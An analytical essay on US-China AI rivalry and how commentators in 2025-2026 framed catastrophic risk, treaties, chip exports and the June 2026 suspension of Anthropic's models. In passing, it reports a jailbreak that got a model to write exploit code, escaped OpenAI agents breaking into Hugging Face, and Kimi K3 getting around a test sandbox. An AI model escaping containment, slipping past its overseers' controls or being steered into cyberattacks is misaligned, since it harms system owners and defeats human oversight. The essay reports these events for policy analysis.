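Alex Capri, a senior lecturer at the National University of Singapore's business school, doubts that the US or Chinese government would sign a safety treaty. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would be safer if both held back, but each speeds up because it fears the other will. The editors summed up the article with the line "Unrestrained military AI could doom us all". Capri thinks faulty or compromised AI could start a war, even a world war. He also sees a threat to "humanity's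 very survival" as systems approach AGI and then superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Unlike Fu, Capri blames both governments. Washington pays "lip service" to the dangers while it promotes American technology, he writes, and Beijing talks about safety at the United Nations while it promotes Chinese standards and companies. He therefore argues that "middle powers" such as Britain, France, Canada and Japan should build well-funded institutions modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with pooled money, shared equipment and common oversight of dangerous technology. He says they should work with Silicon Valley first, because of old alliances and mistrust of Beijing, and try to bring in both superpowers later.

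Capri's plan does little about the dilemma he describes. An agreement between Britain and Japan doesn't make it safer for Washington or Beijing to slow down. Capri himself says that most middle powers depend on American companies for their critical infrastructure, so they could hardly force those companies to do anything. They have even less influence over Chinese companies, and the plan would bind Chinese developers only if Beijing chose to join. The article still belongs at level 4, because its whole argument rests on the fear of catastrophe and Capri does not use that fear to defend either country.

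Thomas Greminger, a Swiss diplomat who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, is more hopeful about the two governments. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, published in August, Greminger (2026) answers Trump's remark that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period" by citing the one-sentence statement of May 2023 in which scientists and public figures ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He warns that people may lose control of autonomous systems altogether, and that AI could make biological weapons easier to obtain and nuclear war more likely.

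Greminger supports a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, an idea from a report by the Strategic Foresight Group. Governments would agree on what counts as an extreme risk, on minimum safeguards and on how to respond together. He wants the compact to be light, "instead of heavy-handed regulation", and relies on self-interest to make it work, since no responsible country wants a catastrophe. He cites agreements on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation as precedents.

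An article on the website of CISS, Fu's centre, challenges this kind of hope by asking, if the threat is truly existential, "why can't even survival unite humanity?" Experts agree on the dangers at one conference after another, and then the competition resumes. Greminger could answer that governments have not yet felt the danger, and that a shared fear may take time to form. His article is at level 4 because the compact would cover both Chinese and American developers, though it would require less of them than the treaty of May 2025.

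### How would anyone check?

Wu, Capri and Greminger don't explain how one government could find out that another was cheating. Capri mentions transparency protocols and shared evaluations, but doesn't propose giving anyone the power to inspect. Greminger's nuclear precedent fits poorly, because governments that limit nuclear weapons have relied on inspections and on being able to count missiles. Fu, summarising a book by Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, explains that AI is different because making physical weapons leaves traces, while people can develop an AI program anywhere there is a networked computer.

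The R Street Institute cites the same difficulty as a reason not to sign a treaty. The naval treaties of the 1920s limited the tonnage of warships, which foreigners could estimate. The institute argues that AI has no equivalent measure, because the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to what it can do, and outsiders cannot tell an honest research programme from one that breaks the rules. In its view, a country that complied would fall behind one that cheated.

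The treaty proposed in May 2025 partly answers R Street's objection because it would control computing power rather than count parameters. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies make. Governments can track chip sales and look for big data centres, so a training run on that scale would be hard to hide. R Street's objection is therefore overstated for the largest models.

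But computing power is a poor measure of danger. Developers learn to use less of it, as DeepSeek did with R1, so a limit that covers every dangerous model this year may miss some next year. Inspectors would also need to see what a laboratory is doing inside a permitted data centre, because the same chips can run a harmless service or train a forbidden model. If a company publishes a model's weights before the institutes have tested it, a later pause cannot withdraw them. Testing before release would therefore have to take priority over the Chinese preference for open models, which Fu defended as good for safety.

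The institutes are another weak point. Capri points out that a Centre for AI Standards and Innovation replaced the American AI Safety Institute in 2025, which he reads as a shift from safety towards winning the race. Fu describes China's network as open to every stakeholder, which may include the companies whose models it would judge. Each government would have to trust the other's experts or let foreign experts into its best laboratories, and neither seems likely soon.

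Washington already uses control of computing power against China. The proposed treaty would instead set equal terms, which would require Washington to give up its present controls and Beijing to accept limits on its own chips. Some American experts would not even discuss lifting the US controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the official dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls. Such an exchange is attractive because neither country can cheat on it, but it also leaves both free to build whatever they like.

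### Chinese writers or foreign guests?

The strongest statements of catastrophic risk on the newspaper's opinion pages come from the foreign guests. Capri and Greminger both write about human extinction, and the May 2025 article describes how machines might attack people. Fu gives the subject a couple of sentences. Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, comes closer to the foreign guests. His *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (Wong, 2025) warns of deceptive AI and "a world where everyone loses", but is mainly about the influence of smaller countries. Liu (2026), another mainland guest, works at a robotics institute in Shenzhen and argues for cooperation with Britain in *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first*.

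A handful of articles cannot show what Chinese experts think, and some of those experts have said far more alarming things elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, collects such statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI chose them to show that Beijing is willing to talk, but they are on record. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that there is a risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind", and *Global Times* printed his speech. He also signed the extinction statement that Greminger quotes. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". The *South China Morning Post* reported this as news, and the May 2025 article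 had already cited Yao's view that AI threatens humanity more than nuclear or biological weapons do.

State media have continued to print such warnings. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) is an interview with Zeng by a *People's Daily* commentator, and its headline ends "Better slow than sorry". So neither nationality nor censorship fully explains why Fu's article is milder than the foreign ones. Their professions probably matter as much. Zeng and Yao are scientists who talk about what machines might do, while Fu spent her career on relations between governments and looks for the danger in those relations.

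The official language has also changed since Fu wrote in February 2025. In July 2026, according to MIRI, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". A former diplomat writing after that speech could quote Xi and describe the danger more directly than Fu did.

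## Hong Kong writers who reject the word race

Capri and most of the other guest writers accept that the United States and China are racing, and look for a way to stop them. Two scholars at the University of Hong Kong, Boris Babic and Brian Wong, call "race" a misnomer. Babic teaches data science, philosophy and law, and Wong is the philosopher who had warned *South China Morning Post* readers about hubris. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, written for the American business magazine *Fortune*, Babic and Wong (2026) compare AI to a hunt in which both countries do better by working together.

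### The H200 sale

These writers were responding to an American decision about chips. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the American government received 25% of the sales. He had told Xi about the decision, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*, and promised conditions that would protect national security. Senator Elizabeth Warren and others accused him of selling out national security.

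The formal rule came on 13 January 2026, ten days after the essay. American officials had previously presumed they would refuse such sales, but now they would judge each application separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) lists the conditions. The seller has to show that the exports will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, the buyer has to screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that because the chips are made abroad, Washington can collect its 25% as a tariff when they enter the country for testing.

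Washington later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). But Beijing restricted imports to make its companies use Chinese processors, and about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to cross the border. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200 family to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

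### Why "race" is a misnomer

Babic and Wong base their argument on the economics of goods. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. In a typical two-party race, they write, the prize is rivalrous but not excludable. Only one party can have it, and neither can block the other's access, so it goes to whoever gets there first.

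AI models are different, in their view. OpenAI can shut out Chinese users, and its head, Sam Altman, did so, but a user in Shanghai doesn't use up the model for a user in Chicago. The authors concede that each extra user takes some energy, but say this was not why Altman acted.

This argument works for models but not for chips, which prompted the essay. An H200 in a Chinese data centre cannot also run in an American one, and Washington wrote its first condition for that reason. The essay's other example, DeepSeek, also fits badly, because anyone can download its models, which makes them neither rivalrous nor excludable.

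The authors answer that selling chips to China gives American households cheaper electronics and gives Washington leverage over countries that depend on American technology. Leverage is an odd benefit to cite against the race framing, because it is much of what Trump's advisers mean by winning.

Their example of a race is from the 1955 film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. It is an odd example, since neither driver wants to reach the cliff first. Game theorists call this game chicken. If one driver swerves and the other keeps going, neither can do better by changing only his own choice, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

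Their own model is the stag hunt, from a parable by the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a rabbit alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which everyone waits for the stag and one in which everyone chases rabbits, because each hunter does best by doing what the others do. All of them are better off if they wait for the stag.

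According to the essay, some economists use the name "stag hunt" for situations with non-rivalrous, excludable goods. But the usual definition depends on how the players rank the outcomes, whatever kind of good is at stake. Even Rousseau's stag is rivalrous, because the hunters eat it. Whether AI is a stag hunt therefore depends on what each country gains from holding back or racing, and the essay doesn't assign values to those gains.

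### The game in numbers

The illustrative figures below show what one country receives when it and another country each choose either to restrain their AI development or to race.

| Outcome | Stag hunt | Stag hunt with a costlier betrayal | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races, the rival restrains itself | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 | 3 |
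| It restrains itself, the rival races | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Rival's restraint must be at least this likely | 75% | 87.5% | No likelihood is enough |

In the stag hunt, racing corresponds to hunting the rabbit and is worth 3 whatever the rival does. Restraint is worth 4 if the rival also restrains itself and nothing if it doesn't, so its average value reaches 3 only when the rival is 75% likely to show restraint. Even in the game that Babic and Wong recommend, then, a government that thinks its rival is 70% likely to cooperate should race.

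The threshold rises if a country that restrains itself alone loses something it already had, such as its military security. If that loss is 4, restraint is worth 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*), and the rival's restraint has to be at least 87.5% likely.

The third column changes only the payoff for racing against a restrained rival, which is now 5. A country that races gets 5 instead of 4 if its rival shows restraint, and 3 instead of 0 if its rival races too. Both countries therefore race and get 3 each, although they would have had 4 each if both had shown restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is how Capri classified military AI.

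The two games call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, each government will hold back if it has good reason to believe the other will too, so dialogue and openness may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, even certainty that the other will hold back doesn't help, because a government gains most by racing when its rival doesn't. An agreement would have to detect cheating and punish it heavily enough to cancel that gain. Babic and Wong ask for trust, transparency, multilateral institutions and ways to settle disputes, which suit a stag hunt.

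### What would the winner get?

The central disagreement between the race framing and Babic and Wong's essay is whether a country gains more by beating a rival that shows restraint than by sharing with it. The American framing assumes that it does, a premise Graylin sums up as the belief that the first country to reach AGI gains a permanent strategic advantage. Babic and Wong assume that a country that goes it alone gets less than it would by cooperating.

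Much of the evidence up to mid-2026 supported these writers. Chinese models were a few months behind American ones, and Chinese companies gave many of their models away, so any lead was short and hard to keep to oneself. Foreign Affairs also argues that the two countries are taking different paths to leadership in AI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

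Events in the second half of 2026 weakened the case for this view. The delays at Moonshot and Zhipu suggest that Washington can widen the gap by closing loopholes, and *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, says the American lead was already growing. American and Chinese ambitions have also become harder to tell apart. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But none of this shows that a lead can become permanent, which the race framing requires. Nobody has tested that claim, because no country has yet built the kind of machine it is about.

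Some people in China also put a high value on winning. In July 2026, *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reported an academic's warning that China must not lose, because defeat could weaken its power and even its position over Taiwan. The loser of a knockout game is eliminated, so the comparison implies a large prize for winning and a severe penalty for a country that holds back alone. Babic and Wong take all their examples of race talk from Americans (Trump, Amodei and the historian Chris Miller), so readers could easily conclude that only Americans think this way.

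Catastrophic risk can also make restraint the better choice for a government that can count on its rival to hold back, provided that the danger is large enough. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an argument that the risk makes no difference, because if the winner takes everything while the whole world shares the risk of extinction, each government will ignore the risk and race. This is right about a government that expects its rival to race anyway. But suppose the chance that somebody loses control of a machine subtracts 2 from every outcome in the prisoner's dilemma above in which at least one country races. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 3, while joint restraint is still worth 4. The game has become a stag hunt, and the threshold is again 75%.

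Loss of control is therefore one of the best reasons to prefer Babic and Wong's model, but they leave it out. The risks they name are manipulation, deception and coercion by AI, lost jobs, "reckless deployment of AI in conflicts", and a spiral of escalation in which one country overestimates the other. Only the last two come near catastrophe, and Babic and Wong don't say how bad either could get. Their case for commercial cooperation doesn't depend on these risks, so the essay is at level 2 of the scale. Wong had gone a little further in May 2025, when he called AI safety and alignment "vital concerns" that deserved far more attention.

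An older column by Craig Addison, a news editor at the *South China Morning Post*, brings loss of control into the question of who wins. *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* imagines that China builds the first superintelligence and keeps it locked up for fear of losing control. Confinement would make it weaker than a foreign rival with more freedom, so China would give up its lead. Addison doubts that people could confine such a machine at all, and if he is right, winning the race is worth much less than it seems.

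### How likely is restraint?

Public statements suggest that neither government is close to 75% confident in the other. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said in September 2026 that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a conference in Beijing the same week that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. In November Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" agreed with Xi, though none of these remarks commits a laboratory to anything.

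The H200 sale was a small test of commercial cooperation between the United States and China, and the result was poor. Washington allowed the sale, which would have earned money for Americans and given Chinese companies better chips, but Beijing held up most of it at the border. Beijing's reasons were much like Washington's, since a country that relies on a rival's chips can lose them at any time. The two governments could still manage restraint in building dangerous models even if they fail to cooperate on the chip trade.

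The best reason to write an essay about the word "race" is that talk of a race can itself make restraint less likely. In June 2026 a group of British experts warned in essays from Cambridge University that the arms-race framing can become self-fulfilling, as Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reported. In a prisoner's dilemma this would hardly matter, because each country races whatever it hears. But in a stag hunt, every speech about winning gives the other government a reason to lower its estimate of *p*, and once that estimate falls below the threshold, racing becomes the sensible choice.

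Babic and Wong also hope that medium-sized countries will gain bargaining power by combining strengths such as Saudi energy and Indian engineers, an idea they discuss further in Policy Prompt's podcast *The Middle Powers' Stag Hunt*. If a stag hunt needs every hunter, adding hunters makes it riskier. For example, when a country depends on four partners, each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is about 66%, below the 75% threshold. According to the podcast's notes, unity is not a prerequisite, which would avoid this problem. That is plausible for trade or shared research, but less so for a limit on dangerous models, which one large defector could wreck.

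Fortune's Chinese edition printed a translation on 17 January. Its headline adds a call to break the "zero-sum" deadlock (零和博弈), the term that *Global Times* and *China Daily* use against Washington. The translator also rendered "two-player race" as "duel" (双人对决), which makes the idea the article rejects sound more hostile than in English.

In May 2026, Wong and Chan (2026) proposed, again in Fortune, that Hong Kong hold a yearly summit on AI ethics and global governance, open to countries outside the two blocs. Regular meetings might slightly improve each government's opinion of the other.

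### The newspapers keep the word

Other Hong Kong writers mostly still use the word "race", which Babic and Wong reject, and usually ask who is ahead. Chow (2026) reported in *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid 'structural challenges'* that Li Cheng, a colleague of Babic and Wong at the University of Hong Kong, expects China's strengths in energy and industry to wear down America's "moat". In *Who will win the AI contest of the century?*, published in the *South China Morning Post*, Sheng (2025) objects to the idea of a two-horse race only because he thinks every country is competing.

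The South China Morning Post gives its own position in an unsigned editorial of 28 July 2026, *US aims to dominate AI but China’s open-source approach is unstoppable* (2026). Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and Alibaba a preview of its Qwen3.8-Max. The editorial says that China is catching up "in the AI race" faster than people had estimated, and that the two models beat all but the most advanced American ones. It calls American complaints about intellectual property theft "unfounded", but gives no evidence for this. It also discloses that Alibaba, whose model it praises, owns the newspaper.

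The writers then compare cheap Chinese models with the cheap Chinese 5G networks that spread through developing countries, and recommend Hong Kong as a base for mainland companies going abroad. They want China to act responsibly whatever the United States does, which is more than *Global Times* usually asks of Beijing, but they don't explain what that would require. They repeat the call for openness and for "secure and controllable" technology that Xi made at the Shanghai conference that month, but leave out his warning there about loss of control. The editorial is at level 1.

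The Standard, another English-language daily in the city, is even more cheerful. Its April 2026 editorial *Forget the doom and gloom* welcomes the Hong Kong government's plan for an AI strategy and a research institute. The writers hope that Hong Kong can become "a forerunner in the global AI race", and call AI "not a threat to be managed, but an opportunity to be shaped". The dangers they mention are misused data and biased algorithms, so the editorial is also at level 1. They see the race as something a city enters to attract business, and don't discuss whether America or China should win it.

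On 30 January 2026 *Ta Kung Pao*, a Chinese-language newspaper under Beijing's control, printed a column that is also about keeping up, *學習AI和AI學習* by the commentator Kuo Yat-ming (2026). A senior manager of a Shanghai state company had told Kuo that the authorities wanted AI use in state firms to reach 70% in 2027 and 90% in 2029. The managers were anxious about meeting these targets, but Kuo worried that Hong Kong had none and might fall behind the mainland. He wants schools and parents to guard against cheating, but also to let young people use AI to develop their curiosity. Near the end he mentions a possible "tsunami" of job losses and the need to make AI serve humanity "and not the reverse". On a generous reading, that last phrase refers to loss of human control, which puts the column at level 2. Kuo doesn't mention the United States as a rival.

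## June 2026: American models withdrawn from foreign users

Babic and Wong had pointed out in January 2026 that the owner of an AI model can shut people out of it. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to shut every foreign national out of its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everybody. Chinese writers who discussed American AI that summer wrote much more about who owns it than about what it might do by itself.

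### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying system. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organisations that use it to defend their software. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, might therefore give an ordinary user of Fable 5 a tool for serious cyberattacks.

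The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given no details of its security concern. The order came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter cited laws on civilian technology that an enemy's military could use for intelligence work, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

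In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official explained the decision by saying that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that Anthropic had not paused the release when the government asked. The company was Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work and that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws in its tests. Those tests are not neutral evidence, because Anthropic wanted its product back on sale. But if the results are right, Washington withdrew an American model from the world over something a Chinese model could already do.

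It is unclear whether Washington also had China in mind. Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) cites one unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned this in their talks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls. Diversion means that a product reaches someone who is not supposed to have it, who could be a Chinese laboratory or a criminal anywhere. The charge of containment therefore has weaker support here than in the dispute over chips, where slowing China down was a stated American aim.

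The suspension lasted 19 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models.

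None of this restored access for customers in China, because Anthropic had never offered them its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that, for national security reasons, the company does not sell access to Claude, its family of models, in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Science and Technology Daily (2025), a newspaper under China's science ministry, had attacked that policy in September 2025 in the first article of a new column, "Clear Voice". The people who officially lost Fable 5 in June were therefore Americans, Europeans, Indians and other permitted customers, and a Chinese critic of the order could defend them as well as China.

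### "Naive and futile"

In *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, an opinion article printed in *China Daily* on 26 June, Wang and Zhang (2026) compare the order to "Cold War-era tactics" and describe it as part of Washington's tightening control of frontier AI. They blame the US government for the worldwide shutdown and present Anthropic as having no practical way to check its users' nationality, identity and purposes. They argue that controlling AI with "outdated" export rules is "both naive and futile".

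During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept lists of goods that their companies could not sell to the Soviet bloc. The comparison fits the legal method of the June order better than its target, because those lists separated allies from enemies, while the order treated a British customer like a Russian one. "Outdated" is a fair criticism, because customs officers can stop a machine tool at the border but not a model's answer, which is text on a screen. According to Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company has "exported" anything when a foreigner types a question and receives a reply.

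The word "futile" is harder to defend, because the order took effect within hours and its fault was cutting off far too many people. Washington can cut off any user of a closed model as long as the model runs only on servers whose owner obeys American law. Export controls are much less able to stop other countries from building equally good models. Some American critics make this narrower argument, including Graylin and Rosenwasser, who think the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading but can regulate it better at home. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes both American camps. It argues that supporters of strict controls overlook the damage to American industry, and that those who would sell American technology everywhere overlook how much of it would end up in China and Russia.

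Wang and Zhang give the American reason for the order only as "national security concerns". That phrase leaves out Washington's worry about cyberattacks and Anthropic's partial agreement with the government. The company said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law, but it objected to the evidence and the procedure. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), published in Shanghai three days after the order, gives more of this background and begins with a policy essay that Amodei published the day before the order.

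American policy was also inconsistent, which helps the Chinese critics. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Trump had delayed a scheme for voluntary reporting of advanced models because he did not want to threaten the American lead over China. He then signed an order that ruled out compulsory licences, but within weeks his administration demanded licences from Anthropic. The demand was a poor way to persuade the world to run on American AI, if that was the aim. Axios concluded that foreigners would hear "Don't build your future on U.S. AI". South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported that developers around the world were already reconsidering their dependence on American technology.

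### A "supervillain" and its weapons

In July Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the United States the "superhero" of global AI and China the "supervillain". *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (Liang and Hu, 2026), published in the "Clear Voice" column on 18 July, answered him by contrasting American secrecy with Chinese openness. Liang and Hu write that Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June and that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" that the government had approved. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) confirms that OpenAI received a request to limit the release. Liang and Hu call the June controls temporary but don't mention that Washington had lifted them more than two weeks before the column appeared.

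Their strongest evidence is about war. They cite a *Financial Times* report that the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence for the United States, had worked with Anthropic to use Mythos in offensive cyber missions. They also cite American reports that the military used Grok Gov, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to help strike about 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or roughly one every three minutes. That pace may leave people little time to check the model's recommendations, though the figures don't show how many officers shared the work.

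Liang and Hu use the strikes to accuse Washington of "militarization", without raising this question of human control. They contrast the strikes with China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks all countries to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI. That request forbids nothing, and the article doesn't discuss what the Chinese military does with AI. Its case would have been stronger if it had mentioned that, earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", as Bove recounts.

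The article asks Washington to stop suppressing China and to reflect on its own role. It mentions "security risks posed by rapidly evolving technologies" once but names none, so it is at level 1 of the scale. It does make one good complaint, about American priorities. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had just said that China overtaking the United States was the "biggest risk" in AI, ahead of safety and job losses. Given that ranking, it is understandable if Beijing thinks American talk of AI safety is really about China.

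### Claude Code and the "American disease"

On 8 July China's industry ministry warned on its vulnerability database that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing programs, contained a "backdoor". According to The Standard's *China issues backdoor security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code*, the ministry said the tool could send users' location and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without their consent. The warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, released between April and the end of June. The ministry told users to remove the tool or install the latest version, which no longer had the disputed code.

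Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team, described the code as "an experiment we launched in March", according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. He said the team meant it to catch unauthorised resellers and protect the models against distillation, and had since found better methods. Anthropic also pointed out that it doesn't permit the use of Claude Code in China, Quartz (2026) reported.

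Both accounts can be true. Anthropic had a reason to look for Chinese users, since it accused Alibaba affiliates of running nearly 28.8 million exchanges with its models through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba, which has not publicly answered the accusation, told its staff to stop using Claude Code from 10 July. But Anthropic had put a hidden check into a tool that people run on their work computers, and banned users can reasonably object to that. "Backdoor" is still a strong word for the check, because it usually means a concealed way into a system, and this code, as the database described it, sent information out. The advice to upgrade suggests that the ministry's experts thought Anthropic had fixed the problem.

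Many Chinese programmers depended on the tool. Months earlier, an interviewer quoted in ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* had found that nobody in an admittedly skewed sample used Chinese coding tools, and that Claude was the model they mentioned most. According to Quartz, engineers often reached Claude through foreign proxy services that their employers paid for.

Yuyuan Tantian (2026) repeated the warning on 30 August in an article titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The writer opens with Amodei's prediction that powerful AI could make the world "stunningly beautiful", grants that Anthropic's technology is astonishing, and then asks how a company so sure of saving humanity came to stand for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". In June, *China Daily* had portrayed Anthropic as a company that could only comply with an unreasonable order, but this title presents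 it as sharing America's faults.

Yuyuan Tantian repeats the backdoor charge there without Anthropic's explanation. The opening comes closest to catastrophic risk when it says Americans fear AI is "squeezing the space in which humans can survive". This sounds like a fear of extinction in English, but the Chinese phrase, 挤压人类生存空间, is vaguer, because writers also use 生存空间 for the room that people or businesses have to make a living. Either way, Yuyuan Tantian uses the fear as evidence of how unpopular Anthropic has become in the United States.

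### The security minister's list of dangers

On 13 September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine managed by the country's internet regulator. Chen runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, so his words commit Beijing more than any newspaper's do. NDTV Profit called the article one of the clearest accounts to date of how China assesses the dangers of AI.

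Chen puts political security first, writing that abuse of AI by adversaries could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". He expects "hostile forces" to wage "cognitive warfare" with deepfakes, machine-written text and automated social-media accounts that spread political rumours and set people against one another. In the Chinese system, political security means above all the security of Communist Party rule, so a true story about a corrupt official could endanger it, as could a false story about a bank.

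Chen also warned that AI would help foreign spy agencies collect state data and trade secrets, because it can search the internet and build profiles of people on a scale that human agents could not. Chen added that countries that lead in AI might invoke national security to restrict technology, "monopolize" industry standards and build closed-source systems that others must depend on. Here the minister presents a complaint about trade and technology as a matter for the intelligence service.

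An attack on infrastructure is the danger that comes closest to catastrophe. Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical information systems, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Washington had a similar worry in June. Both governments think a model like Mythos would be dangerous if misused, and each worries first about the other using it.

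A successful attack on power or water supplies could kill many people, so Chen's article is at level 2. His points about ideology, spying and monopolies would stand without that threat. According to foreign reports, the article describes people or governments using AI against China, not AI acting by itself. Amodei had called for slower development the day before, but Chen did not mention him, and NDTV Profit found no sign that the timing was coordinated. Other parts of the Chinese government, including the regulator that manages the magazine, do write about machines escaping control. Chen's job as intelligence minister is to look for enemies, which may explain much of his emphasis.

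### Owning the model

If the main danger in AI is a hostile owner, a country can protect itself by having models that no foreigner controls. The events of the summer supported this reasoning. The June order showed that Washington could switch off a closed American model abroad. The hidden code in Claude Code was a reminder that a foreign company can learn things about its users that they never agreed to disclose. And for a few days at the end of June, selected American organisations had Mythos 5 while everyone else had neither model.

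An article on China-US Focus, written in response to Mythos before the suspension, called for "independent and controllable" technology as a matter of fundamental national interest. "Controllable" means the same here as in the chip industry. It also criticised Washington for letting a few companies, and even individuals, direct research. When Washington took control from a company in June, *China Daily* criticised that too. The two complaints are consistent only if the objection is to any American control, public or private.

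Open-weight models remove most of these worries. A hospital in Brazil can download a Chinese model, run it on its own computers and keep its patients' data in the building. Neither Washington nor Beijing can then take that copy away. Liang and Hu cite a *Foreign Policy* article that calls Chinese models the "overwhelming choice" of African developers, who adapt them to local languages. This helps countries that cannot afford to train their own models, whatever Beijing hopes to gain from it.

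The models are also useful for defence. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Prothom Alo, Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. A filter that blocks attackers will often block investigators too, because both ask the model about malicious code. But the break-in doesn't fit well with the idea that danger comes from hostile owners, because the agents had escaped and could do harm without anyone at OpenAI being hostile to China or Hugging Face.

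Open weights give a country less independence than their advocates promise. Users still need chips to run the model, and the Chinese company that made it could stop publishing new versions. Having the weights also doesn't explain why a model behaves as it does, so a foreign government that fears hidden faults has to test for them.

Misuse is the more serious objection, and Bengio had raised it against Fu Ying in Paris. Prothom Alo cites experts who warn that people can modify open-weight models and pass them on with little oversight. When Amazon reported a jailbreak, Anthropic could add a filter for every user of Fable 5. Moonshot or Zhipu could not do that for copies people have already downloaded, and someone who wants an open model to help with an attack can retrain it until it stops refusing. The "hostile forces" in Chen's article can download Chinese models too. So although open models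 protect a country from American monopolies, a security minister who fears AI-assisted attacks on power grids has a reason to worry about them.

Chinese ownership does not keep a model under control either. Prothom Alo reported that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. A Chinese power company that replaced an American model with a Chinese one would no longer have to fear an order from Washington, but it would still need to know whether the new model stays within its limits.

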